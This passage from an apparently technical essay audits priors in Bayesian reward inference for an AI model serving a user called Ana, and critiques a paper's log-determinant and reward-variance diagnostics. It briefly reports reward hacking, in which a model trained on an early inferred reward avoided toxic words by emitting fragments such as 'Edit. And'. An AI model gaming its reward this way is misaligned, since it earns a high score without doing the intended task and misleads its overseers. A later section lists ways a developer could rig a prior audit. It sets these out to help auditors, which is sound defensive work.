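Bou and colleagues report a log-determinant of −196 with one round and −897 with five, while accuracy on pairs hardly differed (76.0% and 75.2%). They conclude that updating in rounds makes the reward more identifiable.

Exact Bayesian updating can't have that effect, because the final posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood of every pair, however the pairs are grouped. Ana's three acceptances lead to the same posterior whether the assistant updates after each one or after all three. If both of the paper's runs used the same pairs, the fall to −897 came from the approximation. One possible cause is that the sequential run had 15,000 optimisation steps and the single run had 3,000.

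The paper doesn't state whether the single run used all the pairs or only a fifth of them, but a rough calculation is consistent with a fifth. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If each had one weight and the prior variance was 1, a log-determinant of −196 means the typical variance had fallen to 0.91. In the simplest Gaussian case, the data's contribution to 1/variance is proportional to the number of pairs, so five times as many would bring the variance to 0.67 and the log-determinant to about −830. If so, the contraction is real, but it comes from having more data, and the extra data didn't improve accuracy on pairs.

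The total also doesn't show how much of the prior is left. On the same assumptions, −897 leaves a typical weight with 65% of its prior variance. The larger model's −1,285 is spread over 4,096 weights and leaves 73%, although Bou and colleagues present it as tighter.

A sum over all the weights can't show which weights the data have informed. Ana's camera choices lower the log-determinant for w and v from 3.13 to 1.40, but the whole drop comes from w, and the variance of v stays at 17.1.

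Treating the weights as independent makes the problem worse, because the approximation can understate uncertainty. Suppose every offer exposes equal amounts of footage and health records, so that Ana's choices depend only on w + v. Suppose also that both weights have Gaussian priors with variance 1, and that the data determine the sum with a precision (1/variance) of 100. The exact posterior variance of each weight is 0.50, since the choices don't determine how the total divides between them. The best approximation by independent Gaussians gives a variance of 0.01. Features from a language model are often correlated, so a measure meant to detect non-identifiability could fall sharply where the reward is not identified.

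Bou and colleagues never vary their prior. They give no value for its variance, and they leave structured priors, such as one that expects most features not to matter, to future work. They describe their prior as a belief that no feature matters more than another. But it is centred at zero and they train on the mean reward, so an assistant for Ana built this way would share her records.

### Spotting unfamiliar inputs

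The paper's other diagnostics are more useful for a prior audit. In one test, the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and asked which signal best separated the affected replies from clean ones. They measured the separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen affected reply scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
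| Toxicity score of the output | about 0.55–0.58 |
| Mean of the inferred reward | about 0.63–0.71 |
| Variance of the inferred reward | about 0.86–0.88 |

The reward variance does well, but this may owe little to the inferred preferences. For a weighted sum with independent weights, the variance is Σ σᵢ²φᵢ², where φᵢ is a feature and σᵢ² is the variance of its weight. Before any data, this equals the prior variance times the squared length of the feature vector, which is already large for unusual text. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the reward variance and a standard measure of distance from the training data. They didn't report that distance, or the variance under the prior alone, as a baseline, and neither of the signals they compared it with was designed to find outliers.

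An auditor should still compute the variance for each decision, because the log-determinant does not show which decisions have high variance. For Ana, the variance is 0.24 for a camera offer and 17.1 for a health-record offer with the same exposure.

The training test is also worth copying. A model trained on the first-round posterior learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Models trained on later rounds wrote fluent text. Training used only the posterior mean, so the difference must come from the mean, regardless of how the log-determinant changed. Reading an assistant's output after training it on an inferred reward can reveal faults in the reward that its accuracy on pairs doesn't. But the researchers could compare the inferred reward with the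 true one only because they had chosen the true one, a classifier, and no classifier exists for what Ana wants.

### How to pass a bad prior

Kruschke says that his guidelines assume an honest researcher and aren't designed to prevent selective reporting. A developer who wants Ana's assistant to share health records could follow most of them and still mislead a reader.

The easiest way to make a prior pass an audit is to compare it only with favorable alternatives, such as probabilities for v = 20 that all lie below 1/19. Using a narrow class of priors whose contamination allows only small values of v has the same effect but looks more rigorous. A flat prior works even better, because power-scaling leaves it unchanged and it therefore passes that check automatically.

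Other methods leave no trace in the final report. Suppose the developer commissions five panels whose estimates of the share of patients with v = 20 vary around 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each estimate has a 23% chance of falling below 1/19, so there is a 73% chance that at least one does. The developer can then present that panel as the source. The developer can also choose tests after seeing their results. At the usual threshold of 0.05, one of the two formal tests for prior-data conflict finds no conflict for Ben and the other finds none for David, so a developer who used a different test for each could report no conflict for either.

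A summary figure can also hide a failure. If the assistant handles 99 camera offers for every health-record offer, 99% of its decisions are robust to the prior, but the other 1% account for nearly all the harm.

Auditors can also cheat by choosing a class that is too wide. If the class allows values of v up to 1,000, no realistic health-record offer passes. Someone could do this to block a competitor or to show that audits are pointless. The plan should therefore justify the widest alternatives as well as the narrowest.

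### What an outside auditor needs to see

Lodging the plan with a third party prevents the developer from changing the tests after seeing the results, but the developer may have run them privately beforehand. The better protection is for the auditor to choose some of the alternatives after the developer has frozen the prior. For that, a written report isn't enough. The auditor needs:

- every version of the prior, with dates, and the raw answers from every panel or language model consulted, used or not
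- the feature list, including features the designer considered and dropped
- the posterior draws, with the log-prior and log-likelihood of each, or else the code and data to produce them
- a log of the offers the assistant decided by itself, to check that the listed decisions are the ones it really makes
- for a reward model, the starting model, the preference data and the ability to score any text, which a token search requires

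Some of this data is private. Ana's choices reveal how she feels about cameras, and a panel's raw answers may identify its members. Kruschke suggests publishing dummy data in the same format when the real data must stay confidential. Readers can then check that the code runs, but an auditor checking that Ana made no choices about her health records needs the real log, even if they can only access it on the service's own computers.
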